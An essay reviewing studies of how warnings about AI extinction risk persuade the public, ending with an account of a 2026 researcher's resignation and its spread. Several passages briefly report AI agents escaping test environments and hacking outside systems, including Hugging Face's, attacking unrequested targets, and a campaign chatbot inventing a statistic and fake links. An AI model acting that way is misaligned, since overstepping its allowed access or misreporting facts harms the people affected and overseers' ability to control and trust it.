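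Extinction also came last in Britain, where the study used a different method, which makes the American result more believable. The top of the ranking is less consistent. Jobs ranked first in the United States, but in Britain they scored little more than half as much as the environment, a theme the American test didn't include. Either the two publics differ, or the top result depends on which harms the researchers listed.

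Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the British experiment, which is a problem for survival messages that rely on fear alone. A speaker can make people angry about extinction, for instance by pointing out that companies are taking the risk without asking anyone. People in the experiment were also more willing to act on harms that are happening now, and that is harder to overcome with better wording.

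The essay supports its case with a real example. PauseAI's biggest protest so far, in London in February 2026, drew around 300 people, while a petition against a data center in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. But signing a petition takes much less effort than marching. The people in Pennsylvania also had a remedy that could work, because a town can refuse permission for a building. In Witte's model, that alone would produce more action, whatever the harm. A fairer test would offer people the same action, with the same chance of success, for every harm.

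### Do extinction stories push out other worries?

Some critics of survival framing argue that it does damage even when it works, because people who worry about a superintelligence that doesn't exist will care less about biased software or fake videos that hurt people today. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

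One group of participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a catastrophic threat, another read five about its present harms, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in style. Afterward, participants rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were in the next ten years, and how big their impact would be.

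The headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one. The increase was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The effects on present harms were inconsistent:

| Effect of catastrophe headlines on views of present harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
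| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if all of them were false, three or four would pass the usual threshold by chance, so the researchers used a stricter standard. Only the +0.18 result met it, and that result is in the opposite direction from a distraction effect. The −0.42 is the only result critics could use, but it narrowly missed the stricter standard, and the larger third experiment did not replicate it.

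Reading about catastrophe didn't make people stop caring about present harms, at least within a single survey. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the study by a writer concerned about extinction, argues that we should expect this in general. One reason is the affect heuristic, by which someone who starts to feel worse about AI tends to see more danger in all of it.

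*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, accepts that individuals can worry about two things at once but points out that this finding leaves open what happens to institutions. For example, a regulator with ten inspectors cannot assign all ten to both problems at the same time.

Participants in every group thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, which agrees with the message tests, but they rated the impact of both about the same. It's hard to see how anyone who was really picturing everyone's death could rate it about as significant as job losses. Perhaps participants weren't picturing it, or perhaps they couldn't show the difference on a scale that stops at 10.

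### Present harms first, then catastrophe

If the two kinds of worry don't compete, a speaker can use both. The pollster Engagious tried this in the summer of 2026 in dial tests with groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each sentence.

In the first round, in July, the script began with present problems and then moved on to catastrophe, citing warnings about it from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Citing experts apparently works less well when the experts are technology executives whom the listeners distrust.

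Before the second round, in August, more details emerged about an OpenAI model that had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked other systems, including Hugging Face's. Engagious replaced the executives with a simple account of the incident. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible. Slovic's work on accidents predicts this kind of reaction.

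Engagious recommends telling the story in this order:

1. Present problems, such as jobs, harm to children, data centers and privacy.
2. The Hugging Face incident.
3. Future catastrophes, including AI that threatens humans on its own.
4. Specific rules, such as government testing, a duty to report incidents and a "kill switch" for emergencies.

The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. The second script also admitted that the danger sounds like Hollywood science fiction, and it replaced one of the arguments about present harms with a better one, so the improvement may not be due to the incident alone. Both scripts began with present problems, so the tests can't show whether beginning with extinction would be worse.

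One discarded argument was that AI makes people dumber. It didn't work because participants who used AI didn't think it was making *them* dumber, though they readily worried about its effect on children. This looks like another example of Weinstein's unrealistic optimism.

### The argument for naming extinction anyway

A message that gets people to act is only useful if the action helps. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about chatbots and teenagers will lead to broad rules that would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability for harm. They compare this to how separate worries about dirty air, wildlife and energy grew into a single environmental movement. They admit that politicians might instead require parental controls on chatbots and do nothing more.

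Yudkowsky and Soares think something like that is the likely outcome. They wrote their case for speaking openly about extinction before the message test, so they don't address its results, but most of their argument would hold despite them. Apart from honesty, they give three reasons for speaking openly. First, the remedies for job losses or deepfakes do little to stop superintelligence. Second, there may be no time to lead the public gradually from familiar problems to superintelligence, since the companies themselves talk about AI that outdoes human researchers within one to four years. Third, in their experience the indirect approach doesn't work. Their friends in Washington have spent years warning about terrorists who use chatbots, without getting anything that would prevent superintelligence.

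The first of these reasons is the most important. Suppose a message about jobs gets ten people in a hundred to write to their representative and a message about extinction gets three. The ten do nothing about extinction if they ask for retraining programs, but they may well do more than the three if they ask for independent safety tests. So the choice of message depends on which policy the speaker thinks is necessary. In the Engagious groups, people supported testing, incident reports and the other proposed rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so someone who thinks such rules are enough hardly needs to mention extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the development of superintelligence altogether, which is difficult to ask for without saying why.

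Their third reason is weaker. The direct approach hasn't produced a ban either, and they say they are not experts in politics. Their best evidence is that officials respond well when they speak plainly, but officials can give them an hour, while the people in the message test read one sentence. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of the Pentagon's joint AI center, praised their book. He doubts that AI is on course to cause human extinction, but after reading the book he thought its proposals deserved serious consideration.

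## Can a talk, an article or a video change beliefs about extinction?

A talk gives people time to follow an argument, which they don't have when ranking short messages in a survey. Soares had about an hour to make his argument at Harvard on March 11, 2026, and his audience answered the same questions before and after the event. Other researchers have given people articles, videos or written arguments. The average estimate of the danger usually went up, though often by only a few points, and nobody checked later whether the increase lasted.

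### An hour at Harvard

Soares began with a 13-minute summary of the case that superintelligence would cause human extinction. The Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, for example that chatbots may be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Before and after the event, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment, assuming that nobody does much to hold the companies back.

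*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on an event attended by about 180 people, 89 of whom completed surveys both before and after it. Their average estimate of existential risk from AI rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which was the smallest increase possible because these are the midpoints of neighboring answer ranges.

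The change depended on how much people said they already knew about the subject:

| Heard about the subject before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The 60% is only nine people, who moved up by about one range on average, and the 20% is only two self-described experts.

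Newcomers' estimates may have risen because they were hearing the argument for the first time. But if that increase lasted, experts who had heard the argument many times should have arrived with higher estimates than newcomers, and the two groups arrived with similar ones. Perhaps the increase wears off, or perhaps people who keep reading about the subject also come across counterarguments. The newcomers may also have been unusual, since someone who knows little about AI risk but spends an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is probably inclined to worry.

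The study had no comparison group, and Soares was both the speaker and one of its two authors. Anonymity made it easier to disagree with a speaker who was still in the room, but some people may have been polite anyway. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second. If they were less impressed than those who answered both, the true average change was smaller than measured.

### Articles and videos

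The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to make the public aware of extinction risks, started testing how news items affect people's beliefs in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out. Its *Paper Summary* describes a study in which 500 American and Dutch adults each read an article or watched a video, such as a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's fears about AI. Their average estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos were more effective than articles.

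The Observatory also asked people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction in that time. Before the article or video, more than 90% did not mention AI. Afterward, an average of 40% added it or moved it up their list. This change is a poor measure of belief, because people who have just read or watched something about AI and extinction will remember it and easily think of AI.

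The Observatory's way of counting successes was also too generous. It counted a participant as more aware if their percentage went up, and as unaffected if it stayed the same *or went down*. If people had simply guessed a new number each time, many of them would have counted as successes. (The average estimates don't have this problem, since increases and decreases both count.)

A second round in April 2023 tested seven news items on 50 Americans each. One was the TIME essay in which Yudkowsky wrote that everyone on Earth would die. These are the approximate average changes from Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News*:

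| News item | Estimated chance of extinction (points) | Concern (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| TIME, Yudkowsky | +11 | +1.3 |
| CNN | +9 | +1.5 |
| CNBC | +9 | +1.3 |
| The Economist | +8 | +1.5 |
| Fox News, video | +8 | +0.7 |
| Fox News, article | +4 | +0.9 |
| TIME, Barten and Yampolskiy | +4 | +1.3 |

The Observatory attributes much of the difference to trust in the outlet. More than 80% of participants had some trust in the Economist, CNBC, CNN or TIME, compared with about 58% for Fox News. But trust in TIME cannot explain why Yudkowsky's essay raised estimates by 11 points while another TIME article raised them by only 4. His blunt language may explain the gap, or it may be due to chance. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 20 points, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 8 points between two groups of 50. The two articles also raised concern by the same amount.

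The Existential Risk Observatory recruited its participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. A commenter on its summary warned that Prolific's users are more liberal and better educated than the public, and that 74% had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Many of the later studies have the same limitation.

### The argument about music

Unlike the Observatory, AI Impacts, which ran the 2023 survey of AI researchers, included a fake argument among those it tested. Its *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports on about 570 Americans who took part in four rounds of what the group calls a "casual little survey". Each person estimated the chance that advanced AI causes extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of the arguments, rated how compelling it was, and then estimated the chance again. One of the real arguments, which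 AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* sets out, is a short version of the case that highly capable AI with the wrong goals would take control.

In the first round, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. Many of them still said they found the argument fairly compelling. AI Impacts removed the counterarguments for the main round of 500 people. In that round, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% gave the same answer, for an average increase of about 1.3 points. If everyone who changed their answer had chosen the direction by coin toss, a split at least that uneven would happen about 7% of the time.

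The fake argument was that AI might contribute a great deal to making music. AI Impacts introduced it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity. It was third worst of the eleven at raising estimates, but participants rated it the third most compelling. Some may have been agreeing that AI will make a lot of music, and others were probably clicking through or being agreeable. A high rating for a message about extinction is therefore weak evidence that it convinced anyone.

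The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates, which seems to contradict PauseAI's advice to cite experts. A reader suggested a good explanation. The argument gave 5% as an example of what experts believe, but participants' initial estimates averaged 24%, so someone who started near that average had a reason to lower their estimate. The ranking is uncertain because only about 45 people would have seen each argument in the main round.

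The first round shows that the results of a talk or video may depend heavily on whether the audience hears the other side. Estimates rose at Harvard even though Kestin raised counterarguments, but Soares was there to answer them. The AI Impacts participants read counterarguments that nobody answered. Most campaign videos reach people who will later read the comments, where they may also find counterarguments.

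### What does "10%" mean to someone who has never thought about it?

AI Impacts also varied how people gave their answers, using a text box, a slider or buttons with ranges. People who used the buttons gave substantially lower initial estimates. The group thinks this is because the buttons included "under 1%" and "1–5%", which made small numbers seem like normal answers. People who used the slider changed their estimates more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to set a slider to the same spot twice.

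The Forecasting Research Institute found a far bigger effect when it surveyed 912 college graduates. When it asked for a percentage, their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. When it showed them examples of very unlikely events and asked for odds, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. An institute employee, commenting on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, said the size of the effect had surprised everyone there, but thought it would matter less for experts, most of whom already had well-considered views.

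A before-and-after study uses the same format both times, so the format alone can't explain why the average goes up, but it does make the numbers hard to interpret. People whose answer can vary from 5% to 1 in 15 million depending on the format do not have a settled belief that a video could raise by seven points. They may be using the survey's numbers to say that extinction seems somewhat more plausible than it did ten minutes ago. The seven ranges at Harvard were also biased, since only one was below 5%, even though half of the AI researchers in the 2023 survey gave answers of 5% or less.

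### Frightening articles and hopeful ones

A survey experiment supplies the missing comparison group. One of the first on this subject, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, told some people in a single sentence that AI brings many dangers and could end humanity. Afterward, 55% of them supported developing AI, compared with 59% of those who read a hopeful sentence and 58% of those who read neither. Pictures of menacing robots from films made no difference.

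Risa Palm, Justin Kingsland and Toby Bolsen tested longer messages in a study published in *Science Communication* in 2025. They gave some Americans an imitation news article of about 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI, and gave others only a short definition of AI. On a seven-point scale, the article about risks lowered people's expectations of AI's effects by 0.80 points and their support for its development by 0.67, and raised support for federal regulation by 0.21. The article about benefits raised expectations by 0.40 points and support for development by 0.24, but did not change views on regulation.

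These effects are much bigger than those of a single sentence, but the article was mostly about jobs, health care, surveillance and schools. That is closer to proximate-harm framing than to survival framing, and the researchers did not ask about extinction. They also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, a rule that could not apply to the control group, which had no article. The final sample had 829 people in the benefits group, 877 in the risks group and 1,330 in the control group. If the rule caused much of the difference in group size, the researchers compared careful readers with everybody, and random assignment no longer guarantees a fair comparison.

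*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes a smaller experiment on extinction itself, run by an Oxford master's student who posts as Johanna. Some of her 1,200 American participants read a frightening article about catastrophic AI, others a hopeful one about ways to reduce the danger, and others a mixture, while a control group read nothing. The frightening article raised the share who called the risk of extinction "extremely high" from 2% to 9%. It also increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most.

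All three articles increased support for a federal AI regulator. The hopeful one increased it slightly more than the others, though the difference could be due to chance. Johanna found that it also made regulation seem more likely to work, and that people thought it more credible. This fits Witte's model. But each emotion was represented by only one article, so any other difference between the articles could explain the results. Johanna also says that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

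Random assignment doesn't stop people from guessing what the researcher wants. Someone who has just read a frightening article about AI can work out which answer would please its author, and the control group gets no such hint.

### Does it help to say that AI "thinks"?

Speakers who warn about superintelligence often say that an AI system wants something or hides something. Critics complain that such language makes people overestimate AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* by giving 718 Americans seven or eight pages about chatbots or recommendation systems. Half read, for example, that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other half read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The wording made little or no difference to their views on who is to blame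 for AI's harms, whether humans could lose control, or whether AI is good for society.

Another 97 people read three published articles about catastrophic risks from AI, a set the researchers call the "Doomsday" packet. Afterwards they had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society, and the data were about 147,000 times as likely if opinion had shifted as if it had not. They were also less confident that testing can make AI safe. The result was inconclusive on whether humans could lose control of AI, the question closest to extinction.

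One reason may be that the questions about control were different before and after, to keep people from repeating their earlier answers, which makes a real change harder to detect. The questions about testing changed too, so part of the drop in confidence might come from the new questions. The randomized experiment was also designed to test something else, and Hou and colleagues judged the Doomsday packet only by comparing its readers' answers before and after. Still, the results suggest that a speaker who wants to change minds should worry more about the argument than about whether to say "thinks".

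### What campaigners claim

The AI Safety and Governance Fund, a campaign group, runs a chatbot that explains why AI may kill everyone. "People are convinced," the fund says on its website. After a reply, users see the question "How helpful was this?" and answer on a scale from 0 ("Not at all") to 10 ("Completely changed my mind"). The average answer was 4.46, which the fund describes as moving users nearly halfway to a complete change of mind.

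The scale can't support that claim. Somebody who finds the explanation very helpful but still disagrees has no correct rating to give, and somebody who already agreed might give a 0 or a 10. The 4.46 came from 24 ratings when Samin (2025) first announced the chatbot in *We automatically change people's minds on the AI threat*. One of the zeros was from a person who had written that they were already convinced. In *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, a version posted on another forum, Samin admits that people who rate a reply may not be typical of those who use the chatbot. A critic there found that the chatbot had invented a survey result of 69% and linked to pages that didn't exist. A test that measured only persuasion would count a false statistic as a success if it convinced people. Samin replied to the critic that such errors are rare and that most conversations are about the arguments.

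The AI Safety and Governance Fund's advertisements seem good at getting attention. According to AIGSI × AISGF, a joint page with a sister organization, about 5% of people who see them on Reddit click, compared with a usual rate of 0.2% to 0.6%. Clicks can cost as little as 10 cents. But people also click on things they think are ridiculous, so a click doesn't show that an ad changed someone's mind. Judging by the comments, the two organizations write on the page that "we're convincing people". The fund was more careful in an earlier progress report, where it said it didn't know how much most people changed their minds because finding out would take a bigger budget.

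A commenter advised Samin to recruit about 300 people on Prolific and have them list the likeliest causes of extinction before and after using the chatbot. That would be better than the current ratings, but it would repeat the weaknesses of the Observatory's studies. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) offers a better model. In its test on immigration, the researchers randomly gave people a persuasive chatbot, a short video of a human advocate, or a video that had nothing to do with politics. For the chatbot about extinction, a proper test would look something like this:

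1. Recruit people who haven't clicked on an advertisement about AI, and don't tell them what the study is for.
2. Randomly assign them to the chatbot, to an article making the same argument, or to a chatbot on an unrelated subject.
3. Ask everyone the same questions, and count those who gave up halfway.
4. Check the chatbot's claims for accuracy.
5. Ask again a month later, preferably in a survey that seems unconnected with the first.

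It would also need enough people. A common rule of thumb for the number in each group is

n ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference to detect)²

If people's estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points, a study needs about 200 people per group to reliably detect a 7-point difference, and about 1,100 per group to detect a 3-point difference. Recruiting that many participants would cost more than collecting 24 ratings, but far less than the $160,000 that 80,000 Hours spent on its first video.

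Even a well-run survey experiment may exaggerate a message's effect in ordinary life. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) found that an AI assistant that openly argued for a position in a single survey conversation moved people by 0.49 points on a five-point scale. An assistant that slipped persuasion into eight weeks of normal use had about a tenth of that effect. Some of the difference must be because hints are weaker than open arguments. But people scrolling past a video about extinction are also less attentive than survey participants, who are paid to read to the end.

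### Fear for humanity or fear for oneself

None of these studies asked people how likely AI was to kill *them*. Most asked about humanity or society. The Observatory's question about concern and Johanna's questions about emotions come closest, but someone could give the same answer whether they feared for humanity, a grandchild or themselves. Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes in their experiments on headlines, including feelings toward AI and signing a petition, but none was a judgment of personal danger.

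The studies don't show whether Tyler and Cook's old finding, that news mostly changes judgments of risk to society, holds for AI. A survey that asks "How likely is AI to cause human extinction in the next 20 years?" could find out by also asking "How likely is AI to kill you in the next 20 years?" Researchers asked people about their own chances of surviving a nuclear war when *The Day After* came out, so the question shouldn't be too morbid for a survey.

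None of these studies tested survival framing against a less personal version of the same message. A study could do this by giving one group an article saying that AI may wipe out humanity, and another group the same article with "you and your children" in place of "humanity".

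## Why did one resignation in September 2026 reach so many people?

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. His warning about extinction from AI reached far more people, through their phones and the news, than any survey experiment had.

### What Coxon and Hubinger wrote

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which an AI model learns from vast amounts of data. On the evening of September 8, he published seven posts. In the first, he wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". In the third, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

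About 80 minutes later Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), a collection of posts by AI researchers, quotes his reply: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10% and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He also called the risk from current models "low", according to The New Indian Express' *'AI could kill us by decade-end'* (2026).

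Coxon was describing what other people believe, and he gave a date but no probability. Hubinger gave a probability and a deadline, which makes his statement personal even though he wrote about "all humans".

More colleagues agreed over the next day. Anna Wang of Anthropic said the view was common among her peers, and Drake Thomas, also of Anthropic, insisted that staff were scared and not doing clever marketing. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he didn't know how likely literal extinction was, but he found the pace of development "frankly terrifying".

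Coxon did not claim to have exposed any wrongdoing. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they are under, but never called it fake. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he was worried that it would have to cut corners later.

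### Congress and the companies respond

By the next afternoon politicians from both parties had joined in. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, accused the companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who usually argues for beating China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed. More than 20 members of Congress called for action, according to Huxiu's *研究员辞职警告AI可能毁灭人类 背后理性主义亚文化浮出水面* (2026), a Chinese translation of an American essay about the affair. In Britain a former Treasury minister proposed an international treaty on superintelligence.

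Some of these politicians were repeating earlier positions. Representative Ted Lieu renewed an old call for an AI "kill switch", and Senator Bernie Sanders, who arranged a briefing for senators the following week, had already proposed banning superintelligence. Cruz's reaction is better evidence of a change.

Anthropic's official statement mentioned its strong safeguards, and Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI company, at first dismissed the episode as a "psy-op". Then, on September 12, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay asking the industry to slow down. It gave two reasons: AI had started to speed up its own development, and in the Hugging Face incident a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

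Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-level access. He also asked companies in democracies to agree on limits to the rate of progress, and asked democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. An hour later Musk posted "Dario is right" (James, 2026, *Elon Musk and Sam Altman Agree With Anthropic Boss*). Altman also agreed and promised evaluators the same access to OpenAI.

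On September 13, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to *I Agree With Jacob*, a software blogger's account of the week (paddo, 2026). They agreed more about the danger than about the remedy. Coxon thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting progress.

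Coxon's resignation may have affected when the companies' leaders spoke more than what they said. Neither of the reasons Amodei gave was the resignation. Altman said OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks, and in July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development.

### Counting the views

Published figures for Coxon's reach range from 24 million to 169 million views. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (Forlini, 2026) gives more than 150 million, while *What will actually cause AI to ‘kill all humans’* (Geudens, 2026) reproduces the first post with 167 million views. The figures differ because the writers looked at different times and sometimes at different posts.

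| Date | Views | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 9 | Over 115 million | First post | Axios |
| About September 10 | 142 million | Views "on X alone", with no post specified | Axios |
| September 10 | Over 150 million | "His X post", apparently the first | Forlini |
| September 10 | 24.1 million | Third post ("kill us all") | Zeteo |
| September 10 | 40.2 million | Hubinger's reply | Zeteo |
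| September 12 | 167 million | First post | Geudens |
| September 13 | 169 million | First post | paddo |

None of these figures is a total for all seven posts, although the summary at the top of paddo's article gives the 169 million as the thread's total. A total would count many people several times, and a view on X means only that a post appeared on someone's screen.

The first post, which accused two companies, had about six times as many views as the third, which contained the sentence about killing us all. The first post therefore accounts for most of the widely cited view count. Many people saw the sentence elsewhere, though. It appeared in Hubinger's reply and in newspaper headlines, and Coxon repeated his warning on CNN and ABC. Forlini, who covers AI for Fortune, writes that this was the first such message to reach her group chat with reporters who don't cover technology. The country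 singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take it seriously.

### The warnings that spread less

*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon with people who had said similar things before. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 because safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and his post got 6.1 million views. Coxon's first post got about 28 times as many. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", which got about 1 million views in 48 hours. There is no comparable figure for Geoffrey Hinton, because he explained his May 2023 departure from Google to *The New York Times*.

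Writers have offered at least five explanations for the difference: personal wording, agreement from people still working at the companies, recent incidents with AI agents, anger about data centers, and luck. The earlier cases help test the first four.

| Warning | Wording | Agreement from serving insiders | AI agents had recently hacked outsiders | Public opposed data centers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
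| Hinton, May 2023 | Odds of catastrophe | Company heads signed the extinction statement that month | No | Not yet an issue |
| Leike, May 2024 | Safety neglected for products | Little in public | No | Barely an issue |
| Sharma, February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | Little in public | No | Opinion was turning |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | A request to pace development | More than 1,100 signed | Yes | Yes |
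| Coxon, September 2026 | "Gambling with our lives" | Several within a day | Yes | Yes |

Leike and Sharma lacked nearly everything that Coxon had, so comparing them with her case can't show which difference mattered. The employees' letter is a more useful comparison. Its signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, it followed the Hugging Face incident, and most Americans already opposed data centers. Yet Lichtenberg finds that no earlier warning produced such an immediate response from both parties, so those three conditions were evidently not enough by themselves. The letter lacked both blunt language about death and a single person with a story about giving something up, so the comparison doesn't prove that the wording made the difference.

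Blunt wording had not been enough to reach so many people before. Yudkowsky told readers of TIME in 2023 that everyone on Earth would die, and campaigners had been saying the same ever since. Coxon's most-viewed post is also angrier than it is frightening. In it, Coxon accuses named companies of acting irresponsibly. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in Social Change Lab's British experiment.

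### Did the insiders' replies make it spread?

paddo argues that they did. When Leike and Sharma resigned, their former colleagues mostly stayed silent, but this time the head of alignment science agreed in public and attached a number. For readers who can't judge the technical argument, that is a strong elite cue, a signal from an expert or other prominent person that people use to form an opinion. The skeptical computer scientist Cal Newport had a similar reaction. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, notes that former employees had made such claims before and calls the replies more shocking.

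The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the episode a preference cascade. In a preference cascade, people who privately hold a view keep quiet until others admit to it, and each admission makes the next one easier. This fits Coxon's claim that executives sound calm in the press and express fear in private.

However, popular threads also attract replies. Wang posted 16 hours after Coxon and Thomas 21 hours after, when the resignation was already the biggest story in their industry. Hubinger replied early, so popularity is a weaker explanation for that reply, but nobody has published hourly view counts that would show whether the thread began spreading quickly before or after it.

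### Hacking, data centers and luck

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who doubts that AI will cause extinction, argues in the newsletter Interconnects that earlier warnings failed to spread, but that the Hugging Face incident and AI's mathematical breakthroughs had made people more receptive by September. PBS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. The incidents did little damage, but Slovic's work on accidents would predict the alarm they caused.

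Most people in Engagious' August dial tests had not heard of the Hugging Face incident. It may have done more to prepare journalists and members of Congress than the public, and they then spread Coxon's warning.

Anger about data centers was more widespread. Opinion had been split evenly three ways until February and March 2026, when a majority turned against them. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey not long before Coxon's resignation, 64% said building data centers rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity rates. Local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first quarter. High electricity bills make people welcome an attack on AI companies, even though they give no reason to believe AI will cause human extinction. This anger probably does more to explain how quickly politicians responded than how many views the resignation got on X.

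Luck may have contributed a great deal, because small advantages multiply when people pass a message on. Suppose each view of a post leads to an average of r further views, through reposts and the platform's recommendations. If r is less than 1, a post that starts with N views will end up with

total views = N / (1 − r)

If both posts started with a million views, Leike's 6.1 million would correspond to r = 0.84 and Coxon's 169 million to r = 0.99. A post that spreads less than a fifth better at each step can therefore get 28 times as many views. The starting figure is invented and real audiences eventually run out, but the arithmetic shows how two posts can differ hugely in reach without differing hugely in message.

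Coxon arranged some of the early publicity. *The Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive story 18 minutes before his thread, and three accounts that cover AI policy shared it within 15 minutes. Interconnects describes this as opportunistic coordination with the media rather than a conspiracy, because departing employees often arrange publicity and nobody, including Coxon, expected such a large response. Daniel Kokotajlo also appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast that week and told its very large audience that AI was on track to take control from humans.

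If this was an availability cascade, as Lichtenberg suggests, Coxon's reach doesn't make his claim more credible than Hinton's.

### What one case can show about survival framing

This one resignation shows that a warning about extinction can spread beyond a small circle of specialists, and that politicians who favor a race with China do not always ignore it.

We can learn much less from this case about whether survival framing usually works. People are discussing Coxon because his warning spread, and Fortune doesn't write articles about equally blunt posts that only 200 people saw. His wording also coincided with every other suggested cause, so no one can tell how far the warning would have spread without it. A researcher could at least test the wording by randomly showing people his thread with or without the sentence about killing us all, then comparing how often they share each version.

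View counts also don't measure belief. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports on a poll from later that month, but by then Americans had also heard from Amodei, Altman and Cruz, so the poll can't isolate the resignation's effect. The view count is consistent with the message tests in which extinction came last, because participants in those tests chose what would make them act, and people can look at a frightening post without acting on it.

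### The skeptics

Some critics thought the claim was wrong. Hamiel (2026) calls it "absolutely preposterous" in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*. Lambert accepts that Coxon was sincere and that many people at the companies share his views, but considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing. He expects AI's work on its own development to run into limits, and thinks AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons deserve the attention instead.

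Others objected that the warning was too vague to assess. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, starts from a standard formula:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

The exposure is clear, since it includes everyone alive. But "AI" is too vague to serve as the hazard in the formula, and Benthall asks what outcome could be "similarly bad" to extinction. Coxon's posts mention systems that can hack anything and acquire resources, but they don't explain how everyone would die. MIRI tries to explain this in a longer argument, but few of the people who saw the first post will have read it.

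Critics also attacked Coxon's credentials. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) records the political scientist Ian Bremmer's surprise that anyone could reach such a conclusion "after six weeks on the job". Coxon told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months, after a longer period at OpenAI. It is fairer to criticize his specialty. ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) calls him a former safety researcher, but his job was to make models more capable. He told those who suspected marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market debut that he had left two months before any of his shares vested. He still had shares in OpenAI.

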